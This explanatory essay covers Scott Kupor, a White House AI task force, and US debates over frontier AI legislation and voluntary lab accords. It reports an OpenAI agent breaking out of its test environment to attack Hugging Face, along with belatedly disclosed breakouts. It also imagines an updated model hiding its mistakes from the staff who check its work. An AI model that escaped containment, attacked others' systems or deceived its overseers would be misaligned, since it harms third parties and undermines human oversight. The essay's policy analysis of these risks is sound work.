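# Scott Kupor and the Super Intelligence Force: keeping the US lead in AI while holding AI companies accountable

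## Who Scott Kupor is and how the task force came about

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force on artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it with three vice chairs. One vice chair is Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. The name reflects Trump's preference for calling AI "super intelligence". The group has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

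Eight days after the announcement, Kupor told the business channel CNBC that the United States must stay competitive in AI while holding AI companies accountable. The dispute is over whether a government can hold these companies accountable without making the country less competitive, and with what tools. Kupor was a venture capitalist before he became a personnel chief, and the task force he serves on has no legal powers of its own.

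A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that develops these models. Statutory authority is power that Congress gives an official or agency by law. For instance, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has statutory authority to demand documents from a company. A president can set up a task force with a social media post, as Trump did, but the post doesn't give the group the right to inspect a lab, fine it or block a release.

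### From venture capital to the personnel office

Kupor has two degrees from Stanford, one of them in law, and began his career as an investment banker. In 1999 he joined Loudcloud, an early cloud computing company co-founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. He stayed until Hewlett-Packard bought the business and then, according to his official OPM biography, ran a billion-dollar support operation in Hewlett-Packard's software division. When Andreessen and Horowitz started a venture capital firm in 2009, raising money from investors to buy stakes in young companies, Kupor was their first hire. He became a managing partner and also chaired the National Venture Capital Association, which lobbies for the industry in Washington.

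*Trump appointee Scott Kupor resigns from some a16z funds, boards* (Mathews, 2025) is the source for much of the public record on Kupor's finances and covers the run-up to his Senate hearing in April 2025. Kupor told the senators that he had helped build Andreessen Horowitz, nicknamed "a16z", from three people and a $300 million fund into a 600-person institution with $45 billion. The firm's two founders had publicly backed and donated to Trump's 2024 campaign.

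In a letter to OPM's ethics official, Kupor promised to resign from the firm. He had already given up his managing seat in 32 of its funds. He would stay on as a passive investor in 38 others but forfeit any unvested share of the profits. He also promised to sell his positions in Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and several other companies, and to leave the boards of several start-ups, including Formation Bio, which uses AI to speed up drug development.

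A passive investor has no say in what a fund buys but still gains when its companies do well. Kupor wrote the letter eighteen months before the task force existed, for a job that involved no oversight of AI companies. It shows what he held then, which may differ from what he holds now. Still, the 38 funds are relevant to judging how hard he is likely to press technology companies.

Kupor took office as director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) on July 14, 2025. OPM sets hiring rules for the civil service, advises other agencies on staffing and runs the federal retirement system. It does not regulate companies, so its director is an odd choice for an AI task force. Neither Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) nor Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) gives a reason for the choice.

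One possible reason is hiring. In December 2025 Kupor announced the Tech Force, a programme to bring about a thousand technology workers into government, partly to work on AI. By November 2026 it had 500 engineers, about half the initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), though Kupor said the programme "is going really well". In August OPM also told other agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans, and it set a government-wide goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers, according to Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. This hiring is relevant because a government that wants to examine frontier models needs staff who understand them.

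His business contacts look like the better explanation, though. Curi introduces him as a Silicon Valley veteran, and his first assignment on the task force is to gather views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries, which has nothing to do with recruitment.

### A month of warnings

The task force came out of a public quarrel between Trump and the leaders of AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a blog post that AI development should slow down to allow more time to evaluate new models properly. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon said his company would also welcome a slower pace, so that capabilities would not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also called for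 slowing down.

Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail the technology needed was a "strong and smart" president, as Pantazi reported in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (2026). Midterm elections were weeks away, and polls showed public concern about AI. In a Politico poll released the same week as Pantazi's article, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. A New York Times-Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters found that 61% opposed building data centers for AI, as did 47% of Republicans.

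On September 19 Trump answered with a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. He wrote that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, but that it would set up an "AI Force" and he would soon name a new AI czar. "Czar" is Washington slang for an official who coordinates policy on one subject across the government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had held the AI post until March, and the White House had not planned to replace him.

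Trump compared the AI Force to the Space Force, the military branch that dates from his first term. Congress created the Space Force by law, and a new military branch would need another act, as ABC News noted in *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). No such act followed, and fifteen days later the AI Force turned out to be a committee of officials who already had other jobs.

A different idea from Trump's post reappears in the task force's instructions. He wrote that the government could use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD" behaviour. Sacks had made much the same case at a Politico conference three days earlier, saying that any talk of regulating AI should start from existing laws and agencies.

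On September 29 Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House, where most of the leading companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary pledge to police themselves. The same day he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Two days later he told Axios that he would name the czar within three or four days, and on Sunday, October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force in another Truth Social post.

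### Who is on it, and what they must produce

Clayton became director of national intelligence in July 2026. He had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. His task force post makes him the administration's second AI czar. The vice chairs are Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Ferguson's position is awkward because the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the task force is supposed to coordinate with. Stan (2026) notes this overlap in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* and adds that the group has no budget or statutory authority.

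Reports differ on Kupor's title. Curi calls him a "co-chair", while Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, lists him, Ferguson and Michael as vice chairs. "Vice chair" fits better because Clayton leads the group.

Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, which formally places them below the task force's less senior leaders. Sacks is also back, but accounts of his role differ. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, lists him as a member, while Riley, citing The Wall Street Journal, says he advises from outside government with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

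Trump gave the task force the job of coordinating federal work on AI so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and providers of critical infrastructure such as power, banking, water and hospitals.

The task force's main product is the report, due on February 1, 2027 if the 120 days are counted from the announcement. Riley writes that it will cover risks, opportunities and how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, followed by recommendations on how agencies can respond better under powers they already hold. The focus on existing powers points the group towards better use of the FTC, the financial regulators and the courts, and away from asking Congress for a new regulator or a licensing law.

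The charter has the same tension as Kupor's remark to CNBC. It requires the group to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" (SI is super intelligence) while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Here the worry is that the biggest labs might help write rules that only they can afford to follow. Clayton clearly gives more weight to avoiding overregulation. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he rejected a coordinated slowdown outright in an interview with CNBC a few days before his appointment.

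### Two camps

The officials around the task force disagree on how much the government should do. Curi describes "competing fiefdoms". Bessent and Wiles worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight. Among other efforts, they supported the voluntary model review, in which the Commerce Department examines a frontier model with the company's consent. Top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have gone through it. But Sacks and Michael worry that new regulation would slow development or leave fewer companies competing at the frontier.

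Curi doesn't attribute the account of the camps to anyone in particular, so it deserves some caution, although Sacks's remarks at the Politico conference fit it well. Bessent's public statements fit it less well. In an interview with Axios published on October 3, the day before Trump announced the task force, he scorned AI leaders who warn of disaster without offering remedies, calling this "alarmism without solutions". He said, "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility." When the interviewer raised the executives who were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He added that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". The quotations appear in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026).

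Curi places Kupor in the camp that favours oversight. His position seems to be that the labs are responsible for the risks of what they build and should manage those risks themselves, with the government monitoring them by agreement. He does see some work for governments. The administration plans to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, and Bessent discussed rogue AI agents with the Chinese vice premier in September. But Kupor doesn't call for binding rules on American companies in the interview. The quarrel inside the administration is therefore narrower than the one outside it, where Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI development. Bessent and Wiles want some checks on models before release, while Sacks and Michael suspect that even modest checks will grow.

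Neither camp controls the task force. Michael is a vice chair and Sacks has a say in it, while Bessent is an ordinary member. But the group answers to Wiles, who also advises the president every day. Clayton's job, according to Curi, is to bring the pieces together, much as a director of national intelligence does with the spy agencies. Curi places Kupor in neither camp. In his interview with Curi, Kupor played down the split and said that everyone in the administration shared the president's aim of winning, though his years in venture capital, which is also Sacks's background, might suggest sympathy with Sacks.

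## What Kupor said about competition and accountability

Kupor gave three interviews about the task force in its first eight days, to Axios (published October 6), Reuters (published October 8) and CNBC (conducted October 12). No video, transcript or wire report of the CNBC interview appears to be public, so the questions and his exact words are unavailable. The other two interviews are the best guide to what he meant by "competitive" and "accountable" on CNBC.

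Kupor told Reuters that he expected the full committee to meet for the first time the following week, so these remarks were one vice chair's views, given before the group had agreed on anything.

### Axios, October 6: winning, and waiting on rules

In the Axios interview, Kupor rejected the charge that the administration was neglecting AI. By his account, it is deliberately holding back on legislation. He told Curi that the "worst thing" the government could do would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a "regulatory schema" on it that had unintended consequences. According to Curi's paraphrase, Kupor also thinks rigid legislation might be obsolete as soon as it passed.

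Kupor objects to rules that treat today's understanding of AI as final, not to all regulation. His objection leaves room for rules that an agency revises every few months, or for a law passed later, when officials know more, but he didn't say whether he would support either. His argument also needs to be tested against existing laws.

Kupor was blunter about competition, saying, "We need to win." He said Trump had ordered the committee to let nothing bottleneck innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path forward. He had earlier pitched the Tech Force to recruits as a chance to help the country lead in AI.

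Kupor therefore seems to use "competitive" in a stronger sense than usual. A company in third place can still be competitive, but a country that has to stay ahead can't accept even a tie, and the closer its nearest rival gets, the more each week of safety testing seems to put its lead at risk. He didn't name the rival in his published remarks, though for Bessent it was China. Kupor also didn't say how large a lead would be enough, so it is hard to tell which safety checks the country could carry out and still keep a sufficient lead.

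He also spoke about public opinion, saying "Our obligation is to demonstrate to the American people that this is good" and adding that officials must show they take people's anxieties seriously. Setting out to demonstrate "that this is good" assumes the answer, which is awkward for a group whose report is supposed to cover risks as well as opportunities. More charitably, Kupor may have been talking about politics, which he had just said was part of everything in Washington, rather than about how the group would weigh evidence.

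Kupor was vaguer about what the task force would recommend. He suggested that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among federal agencies, though Curi cautions that it was too early to know. He said the group was not trying to write a "Ph.D. dissertation".

### Reuters, October 8: companies "need to step up"

Two days later, Kupor said AI companies "need to step up and demonstrate that they are taking concerns" about security and vulnerabilities very seriously, "as do we" (Rozen, 2026, *Trump AI task force leaders to meet on Thursday, vice chair says*). Of his published remarks, this comes closest to the "accountable" half of the CNBC line.

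Kupor told Reuters on October 8 that companies also had to convince the public, whereas he had told Axios on October 6 only that the administration had to. He also spoke to Reuters specifically about security, while the anxieties he mentioned to Axios were general and could include lost jobs or the loss of human control over AI. Companies had given people good reason to worry about security. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other firms then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

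Still, "step up" is an appeal. Kupor named no deadline, no required standard and no penalty for companies that did nothing. His remark asks companies to answer, but accountability normally also requires someone who can penalize them if the answer is bad.

It also came a day after a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most US voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Most also wanted the government to write new regulations for AI. So the public largely disagreed with Kupor's "as do we" and wanted roughly what he had argued against on Tuesday.

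Kupor also told Reuters that he would consult companies in industries including healthcare and utilities to learn how AI could change their exposure to cyber threats. He said Michael would work directly with AI developers, and four or five staff members would work for the committee full-time.

Kupor says AI companies must step up, but Michael, whom Curi describes as wary of new regulation, will be the one dealing with them. Kupor will instead listen to the banks, hospitals and power companies that could be attacked with a model's help. That could make him a useful voice for potential victims inside the task force, but it gives him little direct leverage over frontier labs. And four or five people can't examine frontier models themselves, so any serious checking will have to happen elsewhere.

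### The position in five claims

Kupor's position across the interviews is fairly coherent. Some of it comes from his own words and some from a reporter's paraphrase, so the evidence follows each claim.

1. **The United States must keep its lead in AI.** He said so to Axios on October 6 ("we need to win"), and the CNBC line of October 12 points the same way.
2. **Fixed rules are premature.** This comes from Axios, in his own words about a "static set of knowledge".
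3. **AI companies must show that they take public concerns seriously.** This comes from Reuters on October 8, in his own words, and concerns security in particular. He told Axios that the administration has a similar duty.
4. **Outside audits and company boards can do much of the work of oversight.** This comes from Axios, but in Curi's paraphrase, which attributes the view to "Kupor and other officials".
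5. **Existing federal agencies may share the rest.** This also comes from Axios in paraphrase, and only as one possible outcome. Curi writes of "different" agencies. That they would be existing ones follows from the task force's instructions, which ask how agencies can use powers they already hold.

The first two claims limit what the government may do, and the other three describe how companies would be held to account within those limits. The third carries no penalty, so the "accountable" half of Kupor's position depends mostly on the fourth and fifth, for which there is no direct quotation. He may hold both views firmly, but the public record is much clearer about what he wants to avoid than about what he wants to do.

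The fourth claim concerns third-party audits, in which an outside firm examines a company's safety practices. According to Curi, Kupor and his colleagues believe that such audits, along with direct reporting to corporate boards, have consequences under securities law serious enough to rival traditional government oversight. Presumably, the reasoning is that if an auditor tells the board that a model has a serious flaw and the company keeps telling investors that the model is safe, it risks lawsuits from those investors and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fear of that outcome is supposed to make the company fix the flaw without officials having to write a rule about AI.

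The idea's appeal to this group isn't surprising. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Kupor spent years in venture capital, where investors usually monitor a company through a board seat. It is unclear whether the mechanism would work for AI safety, because securities law exists to protect investors, and the people an unsafe model harms may not own any shares.

The fifth claim fits well with the second. An agency that already has statutory authority can act on one case at a time, as the FTC is doing in its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, so Congress doesn't have to guess what models will look like in two years. A bank regulator can ask banks about AI, and a health regulator can ask hospitals. This approach is weaker for risks that don't belong to any sector. If an agent escapes from a lab's test environment and attacks another company's servers, it isn't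 obvious which agency should have been monitoring the lab beforehand.

Kupor's position as a whole also has a gap, because he didn't say in either published interview whether competition or accountability should give way when they conflict. Suppose an auditor or a government reviewer finds a problem in a new model and recommends delaying it for two months, while a foreign rival is about to release an equally good one. The first claim implies that the company should release the model, but the third and fourth seem to imply that it should wait. Perhaps Kupor thinks such conflicts will be rare, because most safety work is quick or because safe products sell better. Both reasons are plausible, but he would need to argue for them, because keeping the promise to stay ahead and hold companies accountable depends on what happens in these cases.

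### After the CNBC interview

Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that by October 15 the task force had already formally adopted the charter Kupor had told Reuters to expect. If the 120 days run from that date and not from Trump's announcement, the final report is due around February 12, 2027, eleven days later than the earlier count.

The task force hardened its tone at the same time, telling AI labs to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This is much sterner than "need to step up", and it asks for something specific. But the warning came from the task force as a whole, and there is no sign that Kupor wrote or pushed for it.

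Members met again on November 12. An administration spokesperson told Reuters that Michael spoke about progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. The group also discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. This second subject is close to Kupor's assignment, since he had said he would consult banks and utilities, but the Reuters report includes no statement from him.

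Both steps are consistent with what he said in October. Requiring companies to report incidents gives some substance to the third claim, that they must show they take security seriously. It also largely avoids the objection in the second claim, because a lab can report that an agent broke out of its test environment without anyone predicting how the technology will develop. Someone must define what counts as an incident, and that definition could go out of date, but it is easier to revise than a detailed law on how to build models.

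Kupor's latest public remarks came on November 17 at FedTalks, a government technology conference. FedScoop reported only his comments on Tech Force hiring. He plans to add recruitment drives for individual departments, modelled on the NASA Force that OPM and the space agency launched in March. This has some bearing on the fifth claim, because agencies that divide AI regulation among themselves would each need people who understand the technology. Recruitment has sped up since June, when only about 60 of the engineers were at work. But the engineers are mostly early-career workers on two-year stints, and they do all kinds of technology work, so the total is a poor guide to how many could evaluate a frontier model.

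As of early December 2026, Kupor's stated position has not visibly changed. The task force now demands more of the labs than he did in his interviews, but he has not publicly endorsed binding rules or said what should happen to a company that fails to meet its responsibilities.

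## The case against writing fixed rules now

Kupor's case against legislation is an argument from obsolescence, which he gave Curi only in compressed form. Filled out, it runs like this:

1. AI changes quickly.
2. A statute fixes what lawmakers know on the day they pass it.
3. Rules built on old knowledge have effects that nobody intended.
4. Those effects would do more harm than going without the rules.
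5. So Congress should not pass a fixed scheme now.

There is good evidence that AI is advancing quickly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A statute freezes current knowledge if it bans a named technique, but not if it tells an agency to keep its safety standards current. Outdated rules surely have unintended effects, though their severity varies.

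Whether those effects are worse than having no rules is mostly a matter of judgement. Kupor called a static scheme the "worst thing" the government could do, but he gave no reason for ranking it below doing nothing. Someone who expects a serious AI accident within two years might well prefer a clumsy law to no law.

The argument could also justify waiting indefinitely. If fast change is a reason to wait now, it will still be a reason in 2028, and a stronger one if progress has sped up by then. Kupor would need another premise to say when Congress should start writing fixed rules.

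He gave no example of a bill he opposes, so the fairest way to test his argument is against the bills that members of Congress have written.

### What the House bills would fix in place

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would let federal law override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill has six sponsors, three from each party, and went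 to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Both bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The count includes later fine-tuning.

Under the FRONTIER Act, any developer that has trained such a model must publish a report with each new one, covering the model's intended uses and the results of risk assessments. It must also tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside firm every year to check that they are following it.

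The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These companies must retain an "independent verification organization", a government-licensed evaluator that judges whether the plan is good enough and reports at least every six months. Breaking these rules can cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

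| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Trained a model above 10^26 operations and had over $50 million in revenue | Trained a model above 10^26 operations |
| Who needs a licensed evaluator | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
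| Who may change the thresholds | Congress, on the advice of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre | A new under secretary of commerce, upwards only |
| Expiry of the main duties | After three years | None |
| State laws | No state rules aimed at model development, for three years | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, with no end date |

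Some fixed rules would date quickly. Both bills define catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and they list the ways a model could cause it. In June the list covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and by late July the sponsors had added cyber weapons. Political bargaining may explain the change as well as technology does, but Kupor could fairly point out that the list changed after seven weeks.

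Much of the detail, though, isn't in the text of the FRONTIER Act. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the companies' risk plans, and would have to review them at least once a year. The bill also sets almost no rules for how to test a model, the most technical question. The under secretary would license evaluators, who would have to explain in their applications how their methods will keep pace with changes in AI, and would lose their licences if new technology made those methods obsolete.

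The June draft relied more on expiry dates. Its risk plans, audits and ban on state laws would all end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have up to a year to prepare, so the plans and audits might be compulsory for only two years. A scheme that short can't stay out of date for long. The FRONTIER Act drops the expiry dates, so its powers to revise the rules matter much more.

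### The Senate bill and Anthropic's draft

John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have reportedly been working on their own bill. In October it was still far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Without an agreed text, nobody can say whether the bill would set fixed rules or leave them to an agency.

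On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a law would contain fewer details that could become outdated than the FRONTIER Act does. But without licences, the government would lose the FRONTIER Act's way of removing evaluators whose methods had become outdated.

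In June, the company had proposed something much stronger. Its framework called for testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with the government able to block or reverse a release, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### Can a law keep itself up to date?

Defenders of the FRONTIER Act can accept Kupor's concern about obsolescence and still defend legislation. A law can leave technical standards to an agency, set dates for reviewing them and require results without prescribing methods. A law that does all this would not lock in what lawmakers knew when they passed it, and the argument from obsolescence depends most on the assumption that it would. Rep. Jay Obernolte seems to have had this in mind when he said, in a statement from his office, that the regulatory framework had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

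The bill's main test is an example of a duty based on results. A licensed evaluator has to judge whether a company has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it, given how likely and how large each is. The test does not specify a technique, so it could apply to a model from 2030 as easily as to one from 2026, and a company that finds a cheaper way to meet it can use that.

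The slowness of Congress strengthens this reply. McDaniel (2026) reported in September, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. Because Congress acts so rarely, it has more reason to pass a law that someone else can update.

But handing the job to an agency doesn't guarantee speed. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, Khan points out, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Defining AI incidents could be harder. Khan objected that a framework OpenAI proposed in June relied on ideas such as "loss of control" that nobody has an agreed way to measure. The FRONTIER Act makes loss of control of a model a reportable incident but doesn't define the phrase.

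Duties based on results also depend on measurement. To compare a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk, an evaluator must estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and two competent evaluators' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. Such a rule wouldn't go out of date, but companies might struggle to know in advance whether they were obeying it.

Khan also warns that a body that revises its own standards is always open to influence from those who know the technology best, in this case the labs. The usual protection is to make the agency publish its proposals, take public comments and give reasons for each change. The FRONTIER Act requires this procedure, and a new threshold couldn't take effect until 180 days after its final publication. These protections are sensible, but each one slows the updating that was supposed to answer Kupor's objection to fixed rules.

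The lawyers, auditors and paperwork needed to comply with fixed rules also cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than a large one. Khan compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a tollbooth that start-ups reach just as they try to enter the frontier. This objection has less force against the FRONTIER Act than against a flat rule, because a developer that has spent under $1 billion on AI in three years needs no audit. But it still has some force, because a fine of $1 million a day is minor for a company that earns tens of billions a year and could ruin one that earns $50 million.

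These points give little support to Kupor's own position. If slow agencies are a reason to distrust the FRONTIER Act, they are also a reason to distrust his suggestion to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. An agency that takes two years to revise a standard may still be faster than Congress.

The bill's timing is a more serious problem. Khan argues that overriding state laws before the federal replacement works would leave a gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the FRONTIER Act is aimed at. The bill sets no later date for overriding them, but the first federal risk plans are due a year after enactment, and companies could have another year after the first evaluator is licensed before they have to hire one. Passing the law might therefore leave the largest labs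 with fewer duties for a while than they had before. This would be the kind of unintended effect Kupor fears, though it would result from doing things in the wrong order, not from outdated knowledge.

### A compute threshold that can only rise

Kupor's worry applies very well to the provision that sets a threshold at 10^26 operations. Training compute is a convenient trigger for a law because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on which abilities are dangerous. But the trigger only works if the most capable models also take the most computing to train.

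That is no longer a safe assumption. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms. Some of the most capable models in the world would therefore not count as frontier models under either House bill, unless the operations used in later fine-tuning, which the bills also count, put them over the threshold.

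Suppose one Anthropic model is above the line and the others aren't. The company would still be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act and, at its size, would probably need a risk plan and a licensed evaluator. But the plan would have to cover only the model above the line. For the others, Anthropic wouldn't have to provide a report on release or notice of an incident, and the secretary of commerce would generally have no emergency power to suspend them.

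The under secretary couldn't fix this, because the bill gives that official power only to raise the thresholds. The official must review them at least every two years, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Suppose training methods became three times as efficient each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about a ninth as many two years later, when the first review was due. The threshold would have to fall to about that level to cover the model, and only Congress could lower it.

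The sponsors were probably worried about the opposite danger. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so a threshold that never rose would eventually cover routine products. Lawmakers also tend to guard their control over whom a law covers. Under the June draft, CAISI could advise Congress to raise or lower the threshold but couldn't change it itself. An earlier bill with the same threshold would have let the secretary of energy propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could put it into effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

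Kupor is right about this provision. By December, the number in the July bill was a poor guide to which models were at the frontier, and it probably already was in July, since Kaplan was describing the whole year's releases. But the number is wrong because it covers too few models, and a rule can hardly slow down a model it doesn't apply to. The bigger harm is that the public would think the law covered the strongest models when it didn't.

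States might not be free to regulate the models the bill leaves out. The preemption clause concerns catastrophic risks from any "AI model", but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions only frontier models, so courts would have to decide whether a state could regulate a model below the frontier threshold.

The defect is also easy to fix. Congress could let the under secretary lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, or it could cover every advanced model from a company that spends $10 billion on AI, regardless of how much compute each model used. The example supports keeping technical numbers out of statutes, or at least letting someone change them in both directions, but it falls far short of a case for having no statute.

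### Regulation divided among agencies

Kupor's tentative alternative is to divide AI regulation among existing federal agencies, so that bank regulators, say, would deal with AI in banks.

Relying on existing agencies is attractive because they know their sectors. A bank examiner knows what happens when a payment system stops for an hour, which errors in a loan decision break the law and what records banks already keep. Few AI specialists know any of that. The harm a model does also depends on where people use it, since a mistake that is a nuisance in an advert can kill someone in a drug dose. Agencies that already have the necessary powers could also start now, without waiting for Congress to pass a bill.

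But the agencies would be working under old laws, and if a law written in 2026 would be out of date for the AI of 2028, it is hard to see why one from the 1930s would do better. Kupor could answer that broad laws last. The FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices dates from 1938 and still applies to businesses that nobody imagined then. That is a good answer, but it considerably weakens the case against a new AI law, because Congress could word that law broadly too.

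Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that relying on old laws is itself the problem. They borrow the programmers' term "technical debt", which refers to quick fixes that make software harder to change later. They say the government builds up a similar debt whenever it stretches a law written for another industry to cover a new technology. They want Congress to rework the whole system and set up a new expert agency. This is an opinion piece by advocates of such an agency, and old laws sometimes adapt very well, as the FTC's has. But the warning is relevant to a plan that would regulate one technology under many statutes, each with its own definitions.

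The larger weakness is that no agency would be responsible for the model itself. A lab might update a model used by a bank, a hospital and a power company, and the new version might sometimes hide its mistakes from the staff who check its work. Three regulators might each notice something odd without knowing what the other two had seen. Each could tell the companies it supervises to stop using the model, but none would be responsible for making the lab fix it. The FTC could pursue the lab for misleading its customers, but probably only after the damage was done. The Commerce Department's model reviews don't solve the problem, because they are voluntary.

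Kupor could combine the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act would put one office in charge of the models and still let states regulate the businesses that use them, and it would not stop a bank regulator from writing rules for banks. Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs have previewed a similar bill for a standard-setting agency with an "emergency switch" to shut models down, according to Hashim and Irwin. Sector agencies can begin under existing laws, but an office with power over a lab that refuses to cooperate would need a new act of Congress, and following Kupor's argument would delay that act.

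## Accountability through the accord, auditors and company boards

While Congress holds off, the administration is relying on the promises AI companies made in the White House Accord of September 29, a text of fewer than 400 words. The accord includes outside audits and direct reports to company boards, the two tools that Kupor and other officials think can rival government oversight, according to Curi.

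### What the companies signed

The accord begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns public trust. Companies that train and deploy frontier models then take on four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in order:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
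2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve. Kupor wants to spare them from premature rules, but they accepted in the last paragraph that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

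Six executives signed the accord alongside Trump, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. More than 30 people sat at the table. They included Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The lack of Microsoft's signature is a serious gap, because the company develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined a similar set of pledges under President Biden in 2023. Those pledges also called for some outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the pledges didn't specify who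 would do the auditing.

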